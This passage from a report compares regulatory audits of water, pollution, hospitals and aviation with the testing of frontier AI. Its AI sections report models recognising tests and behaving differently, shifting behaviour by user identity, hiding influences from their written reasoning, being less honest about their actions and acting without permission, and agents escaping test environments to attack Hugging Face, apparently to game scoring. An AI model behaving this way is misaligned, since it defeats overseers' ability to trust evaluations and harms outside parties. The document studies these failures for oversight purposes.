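The American Water Works Association, one of the two groups that joined the lawsuit, accepts that the sector needs binding rules. It supports creating a body similar to the one that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. Water experts would write the standards, and the EPA would approve them. In 2025, members of Congress reintroduced a bill to create this body. Its experts would know more about waterworks than the EPA's cybersecurity staff, but the industry would have a large say in how strict its own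 rules were.

Under the 2018 law, systems serving between 3,301 and 49,999 people had to certify by 30 June 2026 that they had reviewed their assessments. This group includes many of the systems least able to hire a specialist, but the law let them certify without showing the assessment to anyone.

### What countries do together

Rivers, research and computer equipment cross borders, though tap water rarely does. On 1 November 1986, a Sandoz chemical warehouse caught fire near Basel, Switzerland, and the water used to fight the fire washed tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine. The pesticides killed eels and other fish for hundreds of kilometres. Waterworks downstream had to close their intakes, and neighbouring governments complained that the Swiss had warned them late.

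The Rhine countries then strengthened their alarm system. Warning centres along the river now pass on reports of spills, and a computer model predicts when the pollution will arrive and how concentrated it will be. At one metre a second, water takes about eight days to travel the roughly 700 kilometres from Basel to the Dutch border, so a Dutch waterworks that hears of a spill on the first day has time to fill its reservoirs and shut its intake. Every country except the one furthest upstream depends on warnings from upstream, so most of them have a good reason to keep the system working.

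Computer attacks can spread much faster. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to run the station by hand. An Israeli company had made the controller, and many of its customers had never changed the default password. Within about a week, American agencies and Israel's cyber directorate published a joint warning that told operators how to protect the device. Anyone who owned the device could use the advice, but neither government could require a small waterworks in another country to read it.

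WHO's main contribution is scientific. Its guidelines give values for chemicals, such as arsenic, that a country can use without repeating the research. Water Online (2026) reported in June that the latest update strengthened the advice on managing risks and on small supplies. WHO deliberately doesn't promote a single international standard. It argues that each country should weigh a limit's benefits against its costs under local conditions, since a poor country could waste money on testing for a rare chemical while its people fall ill from sewage. Regulators also compare experiences through an international network that WHO supports, but the network has no power over its members.

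The Protocol on Water and Health is a treaty run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe and WHO's European office. It took effect in 2005 and has more than 25 member countries. Each country sets its own targets for water and sanitation and reports on them every three years. A committee examines whether countries are meeting their obligations, and members of the public can bring it complaints. The committee mostly offers advice and has little power to punish anyone.

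### Why does nobody audit the world's water regulators?

No international body audits national water regulators worldwide the way ICAO audits aviation authorities. UN agencies survey governments about their water policies and staff, but rely mostly on the governments' own answers.

The main reason is that countries have less to fear from one another's mistakes with drinking water than in aviation. Thailand relies on Kenya's aviation regulator when a Kenyan aircraft lands in Bangkok, but it has much less reason to care who inspects the waterworks in Nairobi. Tourists can buy bottled water. Cholera can spread across borders, but governments usually respond to the outbreak and not to the weak regulator behind it.

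An auditor would also need a standard to audit against. Countries set their own limits for substances such as arsenic, but an auditor could leave those limits to them and check whether a country has enough inspectors, whether laboratories must report dangerous results directly, and whether anyone returns to check repairs. Walkerton would have failed at least two of those checks.

Responding to a bad result would be harder. Foreign governments can restrict an airline, but they can't ban another country's tap water, and a ban would only hurt the people who drink it. Development banks, which lend poor countries money for pipes and treatment works, have more influence. They could pay for an independent audit of the regulator as part of each loan and set aside some of the money to fix the problems the auditors find.

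## What makes an auditor report the truth?

Private auditors usually get their income from the companies they check, as in Victoria's water industry and Europe's medical device market, so a strict auditor risks losing clients to a more lenient one.

### When does it pay to lie?

Suppose an auditor cares only about money. She will shade a report, making the client look better than it is, when

future fees at stake > chance of being caught × penalty

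Suppose a client pays an auditor 10,000 a year and will keep her for another five years if her report is favorable, but drop her if it is unfavorable. An unfavorable report would then lose her 50,000. If the penalty for a false report is 200,000, the chance of being caught must be at least 50,000/200,000, or 25%, for honesty to pay.

The auditor loses less than the full fees when a client leaves if most of the money covers the cost of doing the work. If 8,000 of each fee covers her costs, she risks only 10,000 in profit, and a 5% chance of being caught is enough to make her report the truth. But she may also lose other clients if they hear that she is strict. The Boeing employees who check designs for the FAA could worry about their whole careers.

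A regulator could raise the penalty. Doubling it to 400,000 would halve the necessary chance to 12.5%. But a small audit firm with 100,000 in the bank can't pay a fine larger than that, so the necessary chance for that firm is 50%. A regulator may also hesitate to close an audit firm when few others could take over its clients.

If the client no longer chooses the auditor and can't dismiss her, she has no fees to lose by reporting the truth. But she could still take a bribe, or save money by skipping the visit and laboratory tests and inventing the results. If the penalty is 200,000, she can expect to profit from a bribe of 10,000 unless the chance of being caught is at least 5%. If the visit and tests would cost her 6,000, she can expect to profit from skipping them unless that chance is at least 3%. Both figures are far below 25%, but someone still has to check her work.

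### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

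But the regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them, so a dishonest auditor had little to fear. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. An auditor who did all the work would have lost money even if the client didn't mind the results.

The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits and randomly put 233 of them under new rules. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

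- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

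Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system. The auditors there had not known that anyone might check.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their figures for particles in chimney gases were especially suspicious. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading would pass without standing out. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

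The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, but some cheating continued. Auditors reported particle levels just under the limit at 39% of plants, while the colleges found such levels at 14%.

Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they also reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. The same firm could be fairly honest about one plant and dishonest about another, depending on who had hired it, so the result can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system.

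The plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

This result is less certain than the one about false reports. The 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.40 standard deviations, and a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including those plants' histories of violations.

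The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest audits led these plants to cut pollution because the regulator was willing to punish the worst offenders. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

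### Which reform did the work?

The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers tested them as a package. The best clue is what happened when the accuracy bonus began, a year after the other reforms. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers didn't randomise it separately, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

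The higher fee probably did little by itself. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than under the old system, but the fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor would have earned more by keeping the increase and inventing the readings, unless one of the colleges caught him.

The reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including what the plants spent to reduce pollution. The researchers estimate the benefits at about $7,300 per plant, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also followed the system for only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

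India has since adopted random assignment in national rules issued in August 2025. According to the legal website TaxTMI, the rules assign registered environmental auditors at random and allow penalties including suspension. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains that a government-appointed agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing that agency. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and unclear lines of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. Random assignment will also achieve little if nobody repeats the auditors' measurements.

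### Hospitals under observation

An auditor can report exactly what she sees and still give a false picture, because people behave differently when she is there. In the United States, the Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, inspects each hospital without warning every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether patients did better during inspection weeks.

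"Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals" compared about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after, using records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Among patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions during inspections. At major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points.

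Since the hospitals didn't choose the dates and the patients were similar, the comparison is close to a randomised experiment. The effect could still be tiny, because the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points. The researchers also found no significant change in the problems they examined, such as a common hospital infection, so they couldn't say what the staff had done differently. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Jena suggests that doctors concentrate better when someone is watching, and Barnett compares the effect to traffic slowing near a police car.

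Mortality was lower during the inspections and went back up after the inspectors left. If the effect is real, even an unannounced inspection shows a hospital at its best, because staff know they are being inspected once the inspectors arrive. Inspectors can partly get around this by examining earlier records, which staff can't improve by being careful during the visit.

### Are accredited hospitals safer?

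American hospitals can pay a private accreditor to inspect them or have a state agency do it. About three-quarters pay an accreditor, which also tends to advise them on how to prepare. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected, using 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over.

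| Result | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality. This is slightly too strong, because a small benefit is quite possible. The gap in deaths from medical conditions had a P value of 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.0125 they used because they were testing four main results.

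But accreditation may not have caused even a small difference. The state-inspected hospitals were more often small and rural, and many had no intensive care unit. The researchers adjusted for size, location and teaching status, but probably not for everything that makes a large city hospital different. Both groups were inspected, so the study did not compare inspection with no inspection. The results suggest that hospitals that pay a private accreditor do about as well as those that rely on the state. Among accredited hospitals, deaths and readmissions did not differ significantly between those that used the Joint Commission and those that used one of its competitors.

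Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, replied that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. This is reasonable for a programme aimed at infections, for example, but patients also want to know whether they are less likely to die in an accredited hospital. Pellegrini also counted 170 studies of accreditation or certification, of which 135 favoured it and four found against it. This count treats weak and strong studies equally, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

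*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, found 15 studies that reported better clinical outcomes and five that didn't. Some of the 15 compared hospitals that followed the standards closely to hospitals that followed them poorly. As with the airlines on IATA's registry, the hospitals that followed the standards closely may have been better run to begin with.

*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* followed hospitals over time, which avoids part of this problem. Accreditation brought no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and deaths in hospital may have risen. The researchers couldn't explain the rise. Accredited hospitals might have started receiving sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks, which are severe to begin with, rose too.

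### The inspector's working day

Even an inspector with no reason to lie can miss violations because she is tired or wants to go home. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations the more time they had already spent inspecting that day. They also cited fewer when an inspection might run past their usual finishing time.

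Inspectors also cited more violations at a business if the one they had visited just before had poor or worsening compliance. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if managers eliminated the effects of the working day and doubled those of the previous site. That estimate holds only if the extra violations are real and not a product of the inspector's bad mood.

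Managers can reduce these effects cheaply by scheduling the most dangerous sites first in the day and avoiding long inspections in the late afternoon. Limiting the number of visits per day would also help, but the agency would then need more inspectors or have to visit each site less often.

### Choosing a remedy

The main remedies for unreliable audits address different failures:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
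|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor may not know the business |
| Pooled fees | Companies reward good reports or pay too little for honest work | Someone must collect the money and set a fair fee |
| Rechecks | Auditors invent or alter results | A second team must repeat some of the work |
| Surprise visits | Companies hide problems before the auditor arrives | Key staff may be away, and distant visits are hard to keep secret |
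| Rotation | Auditors grow too close to a client | Each new auditor has to learn the business again |
| Public results | Companies keep bad reports from customers | Reports may reveal secrets |
| Oversight of auditors | Bad auditors stay in business | The overseer needs experts and may be lenient too |

Rotation reduces an auditor's financial reason to lie but doesn't remove it. If the auditor in the first example can keep a client for only three more years, she has 30,000 at stake instead of 50,000, and the chance of being caught must still be at least 15% to deter her from lying. She also still benefits from a reputation for leniency, because she will need new clients. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors there were falsifying more than a quarter of their readings. Rotation may reduce the influence of friendship more than that of money, because some psychologists think auditors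 can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

Publishing results can even make auditors more tempted to lie, because a company loses more from a bad report when customers will read it, and so will pay more for a good one. Publication works best when someone also repeats the audits and publishes how often the auditors were wrong.

Oversight can raise both the chance that a dishonest auditor is caught and the penalty. After accounting scandals in the early 2000s, the United States created a private body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the country's financial regulator also wanted compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress left it out. An auditor may still hope for a job with the client. Waiting periods before such moves would help, and Brundage and colleagues propose them for AI auditors.

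Duflo and colleagues argue that the remedies depend on one another. If a regulator only rechecks reports, auditors still have a reason to be lenient with clients who might rehire them, and random assignment alone doesn't stop auditors from taking bribes or skipping the work. But a regulator that can make only one reform should probably choose rechecks, because without them it can't tell how many reports are false or whether any other reform is working.

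Rechecks work well for pollution because a second laboratory can measure the same chimney a week later. They work less well for judgements, such as whether a safety analysis is thorough enough. Two honest engineers may disagree about that, so a regulator can't punish one just for reaching a different answer. A recheck can also miss fraud if it is as superficial as the first audit. At PIP, the French implant maker, a second auditor who read only the same procedures and documents would probably also have missed the industrial silicone in its implants.

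### Why let companies choose their auditors?

The best argument for letting companies choose their auditors is expertise. Most of the plants in the Gujarat experiment were textile factories, so nearly any competent auditor could handle them. Random assignment could send an engineer who knows little about turbines to audit a jet engine maker. A company knows which auditors understand its product. It can also hire one as soon as the product is ready, instead of waiting for an agency to assign one.

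Competition can also push auditors to work faster and find better methods, while a fixed fee and a guaranteed supply of clients give them less reason to improve. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. But auditors there competed mostly on price, which drove fees below the cost of an honest audit.

Competition rewards auditors for giving clients what they want, which is strictness if a client wants to find its own faults and leniency if it only needs a certificate. Large, well-known audit firms have more reputation to lose, but this doesn't always keep them honest. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared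 to have more business at stake.

A regulator can keep much of the expertise without letting companies choose their auditors. It can list the auditors qualified for each type of product, pick one at random and keep that auditor in place for several years, so that the effort of learning the business is worthwhile. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work such as financial audits. The company can still hire any adviser to help find problems early, as long as the regulator relies on the report of the randomly chosen auditor.

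## Can advanced AI be tested as aircraft and medicines are?

AI developers evaluate a new model by giving it large sets of tasks, such as repairing faulty software or answering questions about viruses, and scoring the results. They also have red teams try to make it do things it should refuse. These tests closely resemble those in aviation and medicine, but a good result is harder to interpret because a frontier model has no single purpose and nobody can explain in detail how it produces its answers.

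### What is the system, and how good must it be?

Bloomfield and Rushby ask four questions about any system that could do serious harm. What is the system? How good does it have to be? How should the possible harm change the way engineers develop it? How much should people trust it?

In aviation, the system being tested is the whole aircraft. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software on its own, because a program that is harmless in one aircraft may be deadly in another, as the flight-control software MCAS was in the 737 MAX.

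An AI developer often doesn't know what system its model will become part of. One customer may use the model to summarise meetings, while another connects it to a hospital's records or lets it run a company's computers. The hazards come from these surroundings, so testing the model alone can't show whether any of these uses is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend choosing some representative uses and analysing each one as aircraft engineers would. This means describing the surroundings, listing what could go wrong, writing safety requirements and checking that they cover every hazard before testing whether the system meets them.

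AI has no agreed safety target like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby consider choosing a target a social and political question, since it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They cite one judgement that the tolerable risk of death from a self-driving car is 100 times lower than from a human driver. They also criticise international commitments on AI for concentrating on extreme misuse, because a small fault can matter if enough people encounter it. For example, a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million would do so 1,000 times a day if it had a billion conversations a day.

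### How a frontier model differs from an aircraft or a drug

| | Airliner | Medicine | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Detailed requirements for each function | A defined formula, dose and use | Broad aims, such as being helpful and refusing dangerous requests |
| Change between versions | Slow, with a review of each change | The approved formula stays the same | A new version every few months or weeks |
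| Range of use | Trained crews fly it within set limits | Doctors mostly prescribe it for known illnesses | Almost anything a user can describe |
| Knowledge of how it fails | Engineers can usually trace a failure to its cause | Often partial, so regulators rely on trials | Poor |
| Service history | Decades of flights by similar designs | Years of side-effect reports for older drugs | Heavy use, but only for months |

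In some ways, a frontier model is more like a drug than an aircraft. Regulators have approved many drugs before anyone understood how they worked, because trials showed that patients did better. But a trial covers one drug for one use, and its result stays relevant because the drug doesn't change.

If John Downer is right that airliners owe their reliability mainly to experience with similar designs, AI lacks what aviation depends on most. Experience with popular chatbots builds up quickly, but a new version can be worse than the last. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, in internal tests the newer model was less honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission, and OpenAI withheld it. The tests caught a problem that experience with the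 earlier model would not have revealed.

### Will safety practices become rituals?

Some people who work on AI safety expect most practices from aviation to fail in AI. A pilot's checklist works because engineers know which mistakes cause crashes and which steps prevent them. AI developers mostly lack that knowledge, so they may adopt expensive procedures that don't fit the problem. Staff would then learn that skipping a step has no visible consequence, and managers would keep signing the forms. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 space shuttle Challenger explosion.

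Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, share some of this worry, describing much of the auditing and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". But they reject the idea that AI is too new for safety engineering, because safety engineers study organisations as well as devices. These engineers look for constant time pressure, hidden risks and cultures in which nobody passes on bad news. For example, NASA launched Challenger even though some people there and at its contractors knew that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail in the cold.

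OpenAI's recent history supports this reply. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes emails from two employees who worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees said executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. The company told the Times that it takes safety concerns seriously. Its executives could have acted on the warning without understanding how the models worked.

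The sceptics are probably right about methods that require knowing how a system fails, such as multiplying the failure rates of separate parts, but they are less convincing about methods that depend on how people behave. Ouyang reports in *Stratospheric safety standards* that a team led by MIT researchers wants doctors to report unsafe AI tools under the kind of limited immunity that pilots have for unintentional mistakes. These reports would be useful even if nobody yet knew why a tool had failed.

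### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

Randomised trials, long used in medicine, have worked fairly well for AI too. Leading models do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, so governments and developers worry that these models could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. But a beginner also has to handle cells and equipment correctly, and a written test can't show whether a model helps with that.

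For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

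The researchers had chosen completion of all three central tasks as the main outcome beforehand, as a drug company has to. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than half the time. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

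People in the AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, but they rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, they came to think AI had helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial is good evidence that a model can do very well on written tests without making a beginner very successful in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about current models, because the trial ended in August 2025, its results came out in February 2026, and developers have released much more capable models since. Researchers may need to repeat such trials regularly, and the models tested will be out of date by the time each trial ends.

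Hong and colleagues also used models without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests. This was the right way to measure how much a model could help, but the result doesn't show how well a developer's safeguards would prevent misuse.

### AI in certified devices and aircraft

Regulators already approve AI for narrow jobs, such as looking for signs of disease in medical scans. The manufacturer of such a device may want to retrain the software as it collects more scans, but a significant change to an approved device normally needs another review by the FDA. In 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

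Suppose a device looks for strokes in brain scans. The plan might let the maker retrain it for a new brand of scanner, as long as it still finds 95% of the strokes in a set of scans not used in training. The maker would have to apply again if it wanted the device to look for tumours as well.

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed guidance on machine learning in November 2025 that starts with the conditions in which the AI will operate. For example, the maker of a camera system that recognises runways would have to specify the light and weather the system can handle, then show that the training images cover those conditions and test the system on images not used in training.

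Both methods suit a narrow task with answers that people can check. A frontier developer can't list the conditions its model will be used in, because users can ask it almost anything. Advance approval also works badly when nobody can predict what a change will do. For instance, training that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a simpler, thoroughly tested mechanism, which they call a guard, around the AI to block unsafe actions. For example, a drug pump could have a fixed maximum dose, whatever the AI recommends. A guard works well if checking an answer is easier than producing it, as it is for a dose. But finding a flaw hidden in a long computer program can be as hard as writing the program. If the guard is another AI model, both models may also miss the same flaw, as separately written programs failed on the same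 inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

### What if the model recognises the test?

Airport screeners did better when they recognised the tester's bag, and an AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Manek (2026) points out in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* that this makes benchmark results harder to interpret.

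Researchers from Apollo Research and MATS, a training programme, studied 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations (The Decoder, *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*). Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the result an "urgent sign" that its scenarios had to become more realistic.

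Models can also react to the person they appear to be talking to. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented colleagues of those people, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. In one task, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. Its stated confidence was on average 1.4 percentage points lower with the well-known AI people than with ordinary Americans.

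Some individuals had a larger effect. Claude's stated confidence was 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat borderline requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious.

These average effects are small, and Zhong and colleagues did not find them obviously harmful. The study varied the user's identity, not whether the task looked like a test. But many safety tests use invented names, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with certain real people.

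Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal the problem. Zhong and colleagues compared 24 models from several developers and found that some older ones often mentioned there who the user was. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, but some of them still behaved differently depending on the user.

Testers can look for such effects by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, much as Ball's team compared announced and unannounced inspections of drug factories. If the model behaves worse without the signs, its ordinary test results overstate how well it behaves. If it behaves the same, the result is less informative, because the model may have detected that both versions were tests, so testers should also examine records of real use.

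### Faulty answer keys

A benchmark can also mark correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers widely used to compare their models. Automated tests check each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

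The audit therefore found at least 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the set. The remaining 362 problems probably have a lower fault rate, because OpenAI chose to examine the ones that models often failed to solve. Even so, the faults could easily account for a gap of a few percentage points between two strong models. Professional programmers had screened the set for such faults before OpenAI released it in 2024, so a single round of human checking was not enough.

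Medical laboratories check their equipment with samples whose contents they already know. Benchmark makers could similarly have several experts solve each problem independently, then check whether the automated tests accept all their solutions.

### When tests harm outsiders

Test pilots can fly a new aircraft over the sea, where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone below. AI developers relied on software barriers to keep their tests from affecting other people, and in 2026 several disclosed that the barriers had failed. DT Next reports that models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers without the developers' knowledge.

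In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated independently and published their reports in August, on the same day as OpenAI's. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. If so, the test itself was their main reason for attacking.

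In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. During the two-week pause, it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs. By November, it was training frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from their isolated environments so that its engineers can find the gaps.

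Isolation makes tests safer but can make them easier to recognise, because a model may detect that websites normally available are missing. Waterworks testbeds are similarly unrealistic. A developer probably has to test dangerous abilities in isolation and then widen the model's access in stages, monitoring it closely at each stage. OpenAI now moves its models from research to use by its own staff and then by the public, with a safety review before each step.

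### Can a safety case join the results together?

A developer could use a safety case to explain what its test results add up to, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model won't secretly work against it. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
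- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Writing the claims down makes the argument's weaknesses easier to see. The second claim is doubtful if models recognise tests, and the fourth if their written reasoning leaves out what influenced them, as it often did when Zhong and colleagues changed the user's identity.

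Bloomfield and Rushby would also expect the developer to justify the step from what it measured to what it claims. Nobody has a good theory connecting a red team's failure to provoke sabotage with how the model will behave in use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing every serious doubt into the safety case, where the developer must refute it or openly accept it as a risk.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that most AI safety cases start too late. The developer trains a model, tests it and then argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test results are only part of their evidence. The paper also criticises an AI safety case that claimed a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, because the case cited evidence without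 explaining why it was enough.

They want developers to start the safety case before training, for instance by deciding how to limit what a model learns about weapons, and to keep it up to date until they retire the model. Otherwise, they warn, the safety case could become "paper safety", a document that only approves a decision without scrutinizing it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

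That is a reasonable reply, but they have not shown that the method makes AI safer. Their worked example shows how to lay out an argument, and they concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will probably work poorly for AI. They also recommend a British principle under which a company reduces a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This works for a chemical leak, but if a model could cause human extinction, almost any cost might be worth paying. The principle would then do little to help a developer decide when the model is safe enough to use.

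On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed starting earlier, by requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

The Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how the process should work. Someone else on the team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the people training the model have to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

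This answers part of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues, because OpenAI would have to make its case while it can still change the training. But the dissenter works with the people who wrote the case, and the leaders who can stop a run also want new models to sell. If nobody ever uses the veto, outsiders will struggle to tell whether every case was good or the review has become a formality. OpenAI could help by publishing how many cases its reviewers reject and what it changes as a result.

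## Can AI developers be audited as airlines and drug makers are?

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could find out whether its senior leaders ever veto a training run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside auditors check such things at every leading AI developer.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that already test or audit AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and that would get more work if audits became normal. But the authors are blunt about how little today's audits can show.

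### Why audit the whole company?

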